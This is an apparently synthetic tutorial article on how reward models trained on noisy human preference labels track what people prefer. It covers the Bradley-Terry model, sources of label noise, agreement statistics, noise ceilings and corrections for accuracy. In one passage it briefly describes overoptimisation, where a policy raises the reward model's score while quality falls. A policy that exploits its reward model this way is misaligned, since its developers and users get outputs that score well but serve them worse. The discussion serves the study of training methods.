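# How well reward models track human preferences when trained on noisy judgements

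## What a reward model is and where noise enters

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and an output and returns a numerical score for how good the output is. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person (an annotator) looks at two outputs for the same prompt and says which is better. Training pushes the preferred output's score above the other's. Developers then use the reward model to score outputs that nobody has judged, either to select among the outputs of another model, the policy, or to train the policy. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

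Researchers train policies on a learned score because people would take too long to grade everything a policy does. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) worked with simulated robots and Atari games, where a policy may need thousands of hours of practice. Their contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds per pair. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach behaviours like a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to the language model GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and called the result InstructGPT. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes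 it alongside reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, with RLHF used for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

Annotators contradict each other and sometimes themselves. This raises the questions of how closely a reward model trained on their judgements can match what people prefer, and what happens once a policy gets very good at raising the model's score.

### From comparisons to scores

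Developers usually start with a language model that can already follow instructions, sample two outputs from it for the same prompt, and ask an annotator to choose the better one. Lambert points out that both outputs may be wrong, and the label records only that one was better than the other. Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons at a time by having annotators rank between four and nine outputs, since a ranking of nine contains 36 comparisons.

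The reward model itself is normally a copy of the language model. Developers remove the last layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that produces one number. To connect that number to human choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians have used to rank sports teams. It makes the probability of preferring output A to output B depend only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

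P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2.3 and B scores 1.3, the gap is 1, and the model predicts that 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%, of judgements will favour A. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. Chess ratings work similarly, with the difference in Elo points giving the chance that one player beats the other. Adding 100 to every score would change none of these predictions, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another.

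Fitting the scores is then a matter of making the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss is

loss = −log P(chosen output preferred to rejected output)

and training lowers its average over the dataset. With the gap at 1, an annotator who picks A adds 0.31 to the total and one who picks B adds 1.31. If 100 people judge the pair and 73 choose A, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(73/27), which is almost exactly 1. If all 100 choose A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, without limit. The dissenters are therefore useful, because they fix the size of the gap.

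In practice, 100 people rarely judge the same pair of outputs. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that a typical dataset has only half as many comparisons as outputs, since it compares each output once, with one other. That is too little data to estimate each output's score separately. The method works, when it does, because the network gives similar outputs similar scores, so a judgement on one pair can help it score others.

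### Using the score

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest use of a reward model and leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n outputs, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy. It writes an output, receives the score as its reward, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy:

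training reward = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y the output, π the policy in training and π₀ the policy before training. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own outputs, is the KL divergence between the two policies, measured in nats. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of preference-learning methods, reports runs with β at 0.05, lowered to 0.0325 for the larger reward models. At 0.05, an output that the policy has become 1,000 times likelier to write receives a penalty of 0.05 × 6.9, or about 0.35, so its score has to exceed those of the alternatives by more than that to justify the change.

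Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give two reasons for the penalty in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers, and it keeps the policy's output close to the kind that the reward model scores accurately. The second reason implies that the score is trustworthy only near that kind of output.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also covers other designs, including language models that write out a verdict in words and methods that fit the policy directly to the comparisons, with no separate reward model. Both still depend on somebody's judgement about which output is better.

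### Four sources of bad or inconsistent labels

Some labels are slips. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on a public set of dialogues from the AI company Anthropic and averaged the score gaps for each pair. In one pair a user had asked how to study efficiently for a test. The label favoured the reply "That's a tough one." over a paragraph of sensible advice. The average gap was −5.86, which under the Bradley-Terry formula gives that label a probability of 0.3%. Somebody presumably clicked the wrong button, or had stopped reading. (The ten models had learned from the same labels, so their average can only show that a label is out of line with the rest of the data. Here it is easy enough to agree.)

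Near-ties also add noise, even though nobody has made a mistake. Another user in the same dataset wanted help with an outdoor running routine. One reply asked what kind of running they were interested in, and the other asked what kind of program they were looking for. The average gap between the replies was 0.0027, so the choice was close to random, and the same annotator could easily answer differently a week later.

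Annotators also disagree because their preferences differ, for example over whether a gold or a silver necklace is a better gift. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found annotators split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one, though neither side was careless. They sorted the causes of such disagreements in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Preferred length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%. Overall, they attribute more than three quarters of the disagreements to causes like these, and conclude that most come from individual taste. The three researchers who did the sorting agreed only moderately, but it would take a very large error to reverse that conclusion.

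The last source is systematic error, which shifts judgements in one direction. Annotators as a group tend to favour long answers, even when the extra length adds nothing. They may also drift in the same direction as a session goes on, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists instructions, fatigue and interface design among the things that shift judgements. Random slips cancel out as more labels are collected, but systematic error does not. Suppose that people who read both answers carefully would favour the short one 60 to 40, while hurried annotators favour the long one 60 to 40. Ten thousand hurried labels would then give much stronger support to the wrong preference than ten would.

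### What the Bradley-Terry model allows for

The formula has noise built into it. Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions that leads to the formula. Every output has a fixed true value. Each annotator perceives that value plus a personal bias, and picks whichever output looks higher. Across annotators, the difference between the biases on the two outputs follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, with the same spread for every pair. If these assumptions hold, 27% of labels will favor the worse output when the two true values differ by 1.

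This formula describes near-ties well but not slips, because it predicts that disagreement will vanish as the gap in scores grows, while people press the wrong button at some steady rate however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95%. For the label on studying, the probability rises from 0.3% to 5.3% and the loss falls from 5.9 to 2.9, so one mistaken click affects the scores much less.

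The formula fits disagreement between people even less well. A 73% majority might mean that everyone slightly prefers A but wavers, or that 73% firmly want A and 27% firmly want B. The fitted gap is 1 in both cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal the underlying mix of annotators, and that rankings of three or more outputs are needed. The formula also treats labels as independent, but an annotator who likes short answers will lean towards them on every pair.

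Groups can have preferences that no set of scores can reproduce. If three annotators rank three outputs as A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. As *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) argues, a single score per output puts all the outputs in one order, so it cannot represent this cycle. The best Bradley-Terry fit here gives all three outputs the same score and predicts 50% for each pair, but the true figure is 67%.

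Trained reward models don't reflect split opinion as neatly as the theory predicts. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on MultiPref's majority labels and measured how strongly they favoured one output. On pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, the average predicted probability was 79%. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, it was still 66%, when it should have been near 50%. Reward gaps were similar whether annotators agreed or disagreed, even when the training data included every individual label, so a reward model's confidence is weak evidence that people agree.

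Systematic errors in the labels can't be detected from how well the reward model fits them. If annotators overrate every long answer by 0.5, the model learns to score long answers 0.5 higher, which makes its predictions of their labels more accurate.

### Three meanings of "tracking preferences"

That last case shows why it matters what the reward model is meant to track. The narrowest aim is to predict the next label. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by annotators in the training groups and 69.6% by those in the held-out group. Whether 72% is good depends on how often the annotators agree with each other, because their disagreement limits how accurately any model can predict their choices.

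A second aim is to rank outputs as people would on reflection, with time to read closely and check the facts. Label accuracy can be a misleading measure of this. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first during training, but for the final evaluation they told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the researchers really cared about. Where the two standards conflicted, a perfect predictor of the training labels would have given the wrong ranking. A model's forecasts of the labels can also get worse without changing its ranking. If every score is doubled, a predicted 73% chance that one output is preferred to another becomes 88%, which is a worse forecast if 73% was right, but the order of the outputs stays the same. Sun and colleagues argue that optimisation needs only the order. That is right for best-of-n sampling, but with a KL penalty,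 doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β.

Most developers want a policy whose outputs people prefer, and the accuracy of the reward model is an imperfect guide to whether they will get one. InstructGPT was trained with reward models of middling accuracy, yet annotators preferred its outputs to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. A more accurate reward model can also produce a worse policy. Suppose a reward model ranks 100 outputs to one prompt, and gets the order right except that it puts the worst output first. Only 2% of the possible pairs include that output, so the reward model is 98% accurate, but best-of-100 sampling will pick the worst output every time. Reinforcement learning also pushes the policy towards outputs that the reward model overrates. If training goes on long enough, the score can keep rising while the quality falls, which is known as overoptimisation.

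Each of the three aims requires separate work. To judge label accuracy, a developer measures how noisy the judgements are and works out the highest accuracy that noise permits, then trains a reward model and compares its accuracy with that limit. For optimisation, they track a second, more trusted measure of quality alongside the reward model's score. Judgement on reflection is the hardest to measure because no dataset records it directly. The developer has to look for errors that lean one way, then collect new comparisons of the new policy's outputs.

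## Measuring how noisy the judgements are

Most preference datasets hold one judgement per pair of outputs, so they don't show how often a second person would have chosen differently. To measure this, a developer draws a random subset of pairs, gives each to two annotators who cannot see each other's answers, and counts how often they choose the same output. The developer also has some pairs judged again by the same person after a delay. The subset has to be random because pairs picked out for a second look tend to be the doubtful ones, and using them would overstate the noise in the rest of the data.

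### Agreement between two people

Suppose two annotators judge the same 500 pairs and choose the same output in 363 of them. The agreement rate is 363/500, or 72.6%. Some of this is luck, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both annotators choose the first output about half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.726 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.45. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A dataset in which annotators all agree on 45% of the pairs and toss a coin on the rest would give a kappa of 0.45.

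Another sample of 500 pairs would have given a slightly different rate. The standard error is √(0.726 × 0.274 / 500), or 2.0 points, so the 95% interval is 68.7% to 76.5%. The corresponding interval for kappa is 0.37 to 0.53. Halving the width of these intervals would take 2,000 pairs.

This formula treats the 500 pairs as independent, which they aren't if one careless person judged a hundred of them or if many share a prompt. The usual remedy is to resample whole annotators (or whole prompts) at random with replacement, recompute the rate, repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that covers the middle 95% of results. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how assistants use remembered preferences, groups its test situations in twos and resamples complete pairs 5,000 times to calculate its intervals.

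The same benchmark includes a case where kappa is misleading. Two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of situations were properly matched. One accepted all 200 and the other 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was exactly 0, because an annotator who accepts everything would match the other 99.5% of the time by chance. Neither number shows whether they would agree about a bad pair, since they hardly saw any. When annotators compare outputs, a developer can mostly avoid this problem by randomising which output appears first, so that the two possible answers are about equally common.

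An agreement rate is hard to interpret unless the paper reporting it explains how ties were handled. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research ideas gave exactly the same answer on 44% of items (the sample was small, with an interval of 30% to 58%). They took opposite sides on only 10%, and on the rest just one of them called a tie. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a similar gap from MT-Bench, a 2023 test of chatbots, where human judges agreed about 63% of the time with ties included and 81% without. Leaving out ties removes many of the hardest pairs, so the 81% describes an easier set of questions. Allowing ties also lowers chance agreement. If the three answers were equally common, chance agreement would be 33%, and 63% agreement would give a kappa of 0.45, the same as 72.6% agreement with two equally common answers.

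Agreement also depends on which pairs people see. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three annotators each judged 400 pairs of dialogues for dementia caregivers. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.52 overall. It was 0.78 for pairs comparing the paper's own trained model with the off-the-shelf Qwen3.5-9B, because most people could see which was better. A developer can therefore get a higher agreement score by pairing good outputs with bad ones.

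### Asking the same person twice

An agreement rate of 72.6% is compatible with very different datasets. In one, all annotators have the same preferences, but each has a 16% chance of answering wrongly on any pair. In another, 45% of the pairs are obvious and annotators choose at random on the rest. In a third, 84% of annotators firmly prefer short answers, 16% firmly prefer long ones, and nobody makes mistakes. Two random annotators would agree on about 73% of pairs in each dataset.

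Showing annotators the same pair more than once distinguishes the third dataset from the first two. Annotators in the third have firm tastes and will give the same answer every time, whereas those in the first two will repeat their earlier answer only 73% of the time. Telling the first two datasets apart requires several judgements per pair, to see whether disagreement is spread evenly or concentrated in particular pairs.

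Few researchers publish retests, and the published ones are small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same assistant responses again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Where they had originally called one response only slightly better, they repeated their choice in 17 of 29 cases, or 59%, which could easily be due to chance with so few cases. In the other 46 comparisons, they repeated their choice 74% of the time. The researchers concluded that the slight preferences were too unreliable to test models on, and used only the strong ones.

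Annotators were more consistent in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where they rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they repeated 24 ratings, they gave the same score 16 times for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and the average change was at most a third of a point. The repeats showed the two responses in reverse order, which is worth copying for preference judgements because someone who always picks the output on the left will contradict themselves on every repeat. As an attention check, the annotators also rated pairs of identical responses, and they gave the top score in 46 of 48 cases.

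*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether annotators really hold the preferences they record, suggests retesting annotators on 5% to 8% of their items. The repeats should come in a later session if possible, with at least 20 other items in between, so that people don't remember what they answered. In the paper's example, five annotators judge 2,000 items each at $0.50 an item, and repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. The paper sets a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats for estimating one person's consistency. That is enough to catch someone answering at random, but too few for a precise estimate. If an annotator gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats, the interval around that 80% is about 18 points either way. With the 100 repeats per person in the paper's example, it shrinks to 8 points.

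### Published agreement rates

The two figures researchers quote most often date from 2022, and Wang and colleagues cite both. OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, plus or minus 1.5 points. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers about 63% of the time.

OpenAI's rate measures agreement between labellers doing the same job, so it shows roughly how repeatable their labels are. Anthropic's measures agreement between researchers and crowd workers, so it also reflects cases where the workers misunderstood what the researchers wanted. If the workers all misunderstood in the same way, they might have agreed with each other far more often than 63%. The rates therefore don't show that Anthropic's labels were noisier. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other slightly more often than the ten people in the memory experiment agreed with themselves,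 though the tasks were different and ten people is a small sample.

More recent agreement rates vary just as widely. For *TaP* (2025), three computer science PhD students, all native Chinese speakers, compared 300 pairs of responses in Chinese and agreed nearly 80% of the time, with ties allowed. People with such similar backgrounds probably agree more often than a broader group would.

MultiPref is more informative because it has four judgements for every pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the dataset as having 10,461 pairs, each judged by two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two crowd workers. Annotators called a tie in about a quarter of the judgements. Zhang and colleagues found that preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2, where three to five people rated each pair. They also report a weighted kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and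 0.39 for HelpSteer2. This measure of agreement penalises a disagreement by the square of its distance on the rating scale, so "slightly better" against "slightly worse" counts less than "much better" against "much worse".

When four annotators have a divergence of 39%, any two of them can still agree more than 61% of the time, because four people have more chances for somebody to dissent. If each annotator independently went against the common view on 12% of pairs, any two would agree on 79% of pairs, but all four would agree on only 60%.

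*Whose Gold?* (2026) uses MultiPref's design to compare the experts with the crowd. Under the paper's own rule for combining each group's judgements, the two groups' labels were opposite on 29.8% of items. Yet both sets of labels ranked the dataset's six language models in the same order. The rankings also held under three of the four other rules tried. Each model takes part in about 3,500 comparisons, enough for reversals in one direction to mostly cancel reversals in the other. A stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that the labels are good, because a reward model has to learn from the individual comparisons, including the roughly 30% on which experts and crowd gave opposite labels.

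Which annotators a developer should compare depends on the question. Comparing annotators with their peers shows whether the instructions produce repeatable answers. Testing whether cheaper annotators can replace specialists requires specialists to judge some of the same pairs. Most public datasets allow neither comparison. *Whose Gold?* notes that few datasets have several judgements per pair and a record of who gave each one. In PRISM, a large collection of conversations with chatbots, each conversation was rated only by the person who took part in it.

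Annotators can all agree and still be wrong. For example, they may all prefer a fluent answer containing a false claim that none of them checked. Annotators can also give consistent answers when retested but interpret the question differently from one another. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Their disagreement would look like a difference in values, but clearer instructions might remove it.

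### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined how dropping the least consistent annotators affects the labels. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They report that removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

No annotator in PluriHarms rates the same prompt twice, so the researchers measured consistency across similar prompts instead. They had three language models sort the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and kept the assignments on which all three agreed. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance they would expect from the same number of that annotator's ratings drawn at random. The ratio is well below 1 if the annotator rates prompts on the same theme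 alike, and near 1 if the theme makes no difference. They counted annotators whose ratio was above the median as inconsistent. To imitate a small labelling budget, they then repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and labelled it harmful if most of them rated it above 50.

The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and across all annotators the correlation between the inconsistency ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. Random noise would not produce this difference, because dropping people who err equally in both directions leaves the average about the same. The researchers also found no trait that would let a developer screen out inconsistent people in advance. Age, education, politics and a range of psychological measures explained almost none of the variation in consistency.

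But a high ratio may reflect careful reading rather than inconsistency. One theme can include both a question about the warning signs of self-harm and a request for self-harm instructions. An annotator who reads carefully might rate the first 5 and the second 95, which produces a high ratio. An annotator who rates both 90 because of the topic looks consistent and strict. This alone could produce a correlation between consistency and strictness, in which case the filter would remove some of the best annotators.

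The size of the effect is uncertain too. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues report that the majority verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% figure could be 17 out of about 91 prompts, or the two counts combined, 28, out of about 150. In the second case, dropping the less consistent half changed only 11% of the verdicts. Since limiting the vote to either half changed some verdicts, part of the effect may come simply from asking different people. The study also has no independent standard for judging which verdicts were better, and it leaves open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

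Their evidence from repeated and reworded items is more direct. In PRISM, one person scored the same exchange, "Hello" answered by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart in 17% of 281 cases where two prompts made the same request in different words. One annotator rated a request to disable a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a rewording of it at 0. These cases show that some ratings are close to meaningless, but not how common such ratings are. The 281 cases come from only three pairs of prompts, which a single researcher had judged equivalent. For PRISM, the paper gives two rates of inconsistency at the same similarity threshold, 19.9% of 683 pairs in the main text and 54.9% of 43,933 in an appendix, so neither is a reliable retest rate.

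### Automatic noise detection

Some researchers try to estimate noise without collecting more judgements. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a software library for finding mislabelled data, on five datasets. Cleanlab flags an example's label when a classifier that wasn't trained on that example confidently predicts a different one.

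| Dataset | Who gave the labels | Labels | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |

The flagged labels are probably not all wrong, although Pan and colleagues take the top two figures as signs of severe corruption. If every flagged label were wrong, 48% of SHP's labels would be reversed, making them barely more accurate than coin tosses. It would also be odd for people to mislabel nearly half of one dataset and under 4% of another.

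A likelier explanation is that the datasets record different kinds of judgement. HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF contain ratings of single outputs, the first for helpfulness and the second for severity of harm. HH-RLHF (the Anthropic dialogues described earlier) and SHP (based on votes for Reddit comments) record which of two texts people preferred. Pan and colleagues' method attaches each label to a single output. Splitting a comparison this way labels the preferred output "good" and the other "bad", even when both are excellent. A classifier given only the losing output can't compare it with the better one, so it will contradict a great many labels even though the annotators made no mistake.

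Wang and colleagues' ten reward models, which do compare the two outputs, contradicted about 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, far below the 39% figure for the same dataset. To investigate the contradictions, the researchers sorted a separate set of HH-RLHF pairs by how strongly the ten models supported the recorded label, then had GPT-4 relabel them. GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label for 16% of the 500 pairs with the least support, 54% of the pairs whose outputs the models scored almost equally, and 96% of the 500 pairs with the most support.

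Automatic detection seems to find real errors when the models' scores strongly contradict a label. Close to the dividing line, it mostly finds hard pairs, for which neither label is a mistake. But GPT-4 and the reward models may share biases that the annotators did not have, in which case this check would count sound human judgements as errors. Five new annotators per pair could settle this by judging a few hundred flagged pairs without seeing the original labels. An error should show up as four or five votes against the original label, and a hard pair as a three-to-two split.

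A low count doesn't guarantee good labels either, because a classifier learns annotators' shared habits just as a reward model does. If most annotators overrate long answers, Cleanlab will tend to miss the labels that wrongly favour long answers and flag the few that favour short ones.

### Labels that contradict the task reward

In robot control, researchers can sometimes check human judgements against a hand-written reward. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, did this for Adroit, a set of simulated tasks in which a robotic hand manipulates objects. In the pen task, the hand has to turn a pen to a target position. Human annotators had compared clips of the hand, and their preferences contradicted the task reward in 60% of cases in one dataset and 55% in a second.

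Yang and colleagues call this noise, but random noise can push the rate above 50% only by luck, because annotators who chose entirely at random would still match the reward half the time. How much luck could explain depends on the number of comparisons, which the analysis does not give. With 100 comparisons, the interval around 60% would run from about 50% to 70%, and 55% would be indistinguishable from guessing. With 1,000, both rates would be clearly above 50% and would need a systematic explanation.

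The cause might be a recording error that stored some labels the wrong way round. Or the annotators may have cared about something the reward leaves out, such as whether the movement looked controlled. A hand-written reward is one person's attempt to put a goal into numbers, and on a short clip it may give a higher score to a hand that is close to the target than to one that is about to reach it.

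Policies trained on the 55% dataset's labels scored 89 with Yang and colleagues' method and 75 with an older method, DPPO, as measured by the reward that the labels contradict. This is also puzzling, because a policy that followed misleading labels should have done badly. But for the pen task Yang and colleagues also trained their policy to imitate the recorded behaviour, so its score may come more from the recordings than from the labels.

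Human judgements of robots are usually better than this. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) had 50 people judge each pair of clips of a simulated figure learning to stand, walk or run. The majority's choice generally matched the task reward well. With 50 votes per pair, random slips by individuals hardly affect the majority's choice, so its remaining disagreements with the reward mostly came from judgements that many people shared.

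Those disagreements did no harm at first. After the first round of feedback, on identical clips, policies trained on the human labels earned more task reward than policies trained on labels computed from the task reward itself. For walking, they reached 87% of the score of a policy trained directly on the reward, against 69% for the computed labels. Once feedback had ended, the policies trained on human labels did worse, averaging 80% for walking and 61% for standing, against 91% and 96% for the computed labels. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to people finding the clips harder to tell apart as the behaviour approached the goal. If so, a noise rate measured on a policy's early attempts will underestimate the noise in judgements of its later ones.

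## Working out the highest agreement a model can reach

The noise ceiling is the highest score any predictor could reach against noisy labels. Researchers often use the agreement rate between two annotators as the ceiling, but this rate is the lowest value the ceiling can take. The true value may be more than ten points higher.

### From the agreement rate to the ceiling

For each pair of outputs, a share p of annotators, between 50% and 100%, prefers the more popular one. A predictor that sees only the prompt and the outputs does best by always choosing the more popular output. It then matches a randomly chosen annotator with probability p, so the highest agreement it can reach on the dataset is the average of p over all pairs.

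Nobody observes p directly, but it determines how often two annotators agree. They agree if both choose the popular output or both choose the other one, so the agreement rate is

A = average of p² + (1 − p)²

If every pair is equally hard, p is the same throughout and the equation can be solved for it:

ceiling = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT agreed 72.6% of the time. With A = 0.726, 2A − 1 is 0.452, its square root is 0.672, and the ceiling is (1 + 0.672)/2, or 83.6%. The ceiling is higher than the agreement rate because a perfect predictor disagrees with a labeller only when that labeller makes a mistake, whereas two labellers can disagree because of a mistake by either one.

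The result is very different if some pairs are obvious to everyone and the rest are coin flips. An agreement rate of 72.6% then means that 45.2% of pairs are obvious. No model can predict a coin flip better than chance, so the best predictor gets all of the obvious pairs right and half of the remaining 54.8%. The ceiling is therefore 72.6%, the same as the agreement rate.

Every other mixture of easy and hard pairs gives a ceiling between these two values. If d is 2p − 1, which runs from 0 for a coin flip to 1 for a unanimous pair, then the ceiling is (1 + average of d) / 2 and the agreement rate A is (1 + average of d²) / 2. Since d is between 0 and 1, d² is never more than d, so the ceiling can't be below A. The average of d² is also at least the square of the average of d, so the ceiling can't be above the value for equally hard pairs. For InstructGPT, the range is 72.6% to 83.6%. The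 published margin of 1.5 points on the agreement rate widens it to 71.1% to 84.7%.

Collecting more votes per pair can narrow the range, but a third vote doesn't help, because two-way agreement already determines how often three annotators all agree. With two options, that share is always (3A − 1) / 2, where A is the rate at which two annotators agree, regardless of the mix of easy and hard pairs. Five votes are much more informative. At 72.6% agreement, five annotators would be unanimous on 41% of pairs if all pairs were equally hard, and on 49% if the pairs were a mixture of obvious cases and coin flips. A few hundred pairs with five votes each would be enough to distinguish these two cases.

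The ceiling applies only to models that aren't told who is judging. If 84% of annotators always prefer short answers and the rest always prefer long ones, such a model can reach at most 84% agreement. A model given each annotator's preference could reach 100%.

### InstructGPT's reward model against its ceiling

InstructGPT's reward models scored 72.4% on the annotators they had trained on and 69.6% on the held-out group. The first score is almost identical to the 72.6% agreement rate, but how close it is to the limit depends on how difficulty varied across the pairs. The models were within 0.2 points of the limit if the pairs were a mixture of obvious cases and coin flips, but 11 points short if all the pairs were equally hard.

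The held-out result is the fairer comparison with the ceiling, because a model can learn the shared tastes of the annotators it trained on. It is between 3 and 14 points below the ceiling. Neither extreme is realistic, since real datasets contain near-ties, obvious pairs and everything in between. But a single agreement rate is not enough to tell whether OpenAI in 2022 would have gained more from a better reward model or from better labels.

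### Correcting an accuracy for label noise

A related calculation estimates how often a model picks the right answer, as opposed to the recorded one. Suppose each label is right with probability r and the model is right with probability a. They match if both are right or both are wrong:

observed accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

Rearranging gives

a = (observed accuracy + r − 1) / (2r − 1)

With r at 83.6%, InstructGPT's 72.4% becomes 0.560 / 0.672, or 83%, and its 69.6% becomes 79%. Dividing by 0.672 also magnifies sampling error, making the margin of error about 1.5 times as wide. At an agreement rate of 60%, the margin would be 2.2 times as wide.

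This correction depends on assumptions that preference data can break. One is that labels are equally reliable on every pair. If every InstructGPT pair either had an obvious answer or was a coin flip, the 72.4% would mean that the model was right on 99.6% of the pairs that had an answer, and the 69.6% would mean 93%. Another assumption is that each pair has one right answer. Where tastes differ, the corrected figure measures only agreement with the majority and counts the minority's labels as errors.

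The most dangerous assumption is that the model's errors are independent of the annotators' errors. Suppose a model is right on 80% of pairs and the labels are right on 83.6%. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 3% of pairs. But the model learned from similar annotators, so both may overrate long answers and be wrong together on 10% of pairs. The model and the labels would then agree on 83.6% of pairs, which the correction would convert to an accuracy of exactly 100% instead of the true 80%. A corrected accuracy should therefore always appear beside the raw one.

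### What a majority vote adds

Asking several people about each pair and keeping the majority's answer makes the labels more reliable. If each annotator is independently right with probability r, the majority of three is right with probability 3r² − 2r³. For r = 83.6%, the majority is right 92.8% of the time with three annotators and 96.6% with five. These figures are also the highest agreement a model can reach with the majority labels, since a perfect predictor matches the majority whenever the majority is right.

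On coin-flip pairs the extra votes buy nothing, because the majority of three coin flips is another coin flip.

| Agreement between two annotators | Ceiling if pairs are obvious or coin flips, for any number of votes | Equally hard pairs, one label | Equally hard pairs, majority of three | Equally hard pairs, majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72.4% | 81.3% | 86.7% |
| 70% | 70% | 81.6% | 91.1% | 95.4% |
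| 72.6% | 72.6% | 83.6% | 92.8% | 96.6% |
| 80% | 80% | 88.7% | 96.5% | 98.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 94.7% | 99.2% | 99.9% |

Collecting single labels on many pairs can give a more precise estimate of a model's accuracy than taking majority votes on fewer pairs. Suppose a developer can collect 3,000 judgements to test a model whose true accuracy is 80%, with labels that are right 83.6% of the time. After correcting for label errors, the standard error is 1.2 points with single labels on 3,000 pairs and 1.6 points with three-label majority votes on 1,000 pairs. However, majority votes need much less correcting, so they are safer if the assumptions behind the correction fail.

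A corrected accuracy has to use the reliability of the labels the model was tested on. In *TripScore*, Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) developed a formula for scoring travel itineraries and checked it against the judgements of 203 travel professionals. Three of them judged each of 1,468 pairs, choosing one itinerary or rejecting both. Any two experts who judged the same pair agreed 71.69% of the time. With three possible answers, the equation for equally hard pairs becomes A = r² + (1 − r)²/2, if wrong answers are split evenly between the other two options. This gives a reliability of 83.9% for a single expert. The same equation applies to tasks in which people pick the odd one out of three.

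The formula matched the experts' majority choice on 60.29% of pairs, which Qu and colleagues corrected to 68.9%. But they used the reliability of one expert to correct a score measured against a majority of three. Under their assumptions, a majority would be right about 96% of the time, so the corrected accuracy should be about 62%. They also report that the formula achieves 82% of the human ceiling, which the same change lowers to 74%. Sampling error matters as much as either correction, since the 95% interval for the raw accuracy runs from 53% to 67%.

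To check their noise model, they predicted that all three experts would agree on 59.4% of pairs, and the actual figure was 59.0%. This match provides almost no evidence about whether all pairs were equally hard. Given the agreement rate between two experts, all three must agree on at least 57.5% of pairs, and the figure exceeds that minimum only by half the share of pairs on which the three gave three different answers. The ceiling for predicting one expert's choice could therefore be anywhere from 71.7% to 83.9%.

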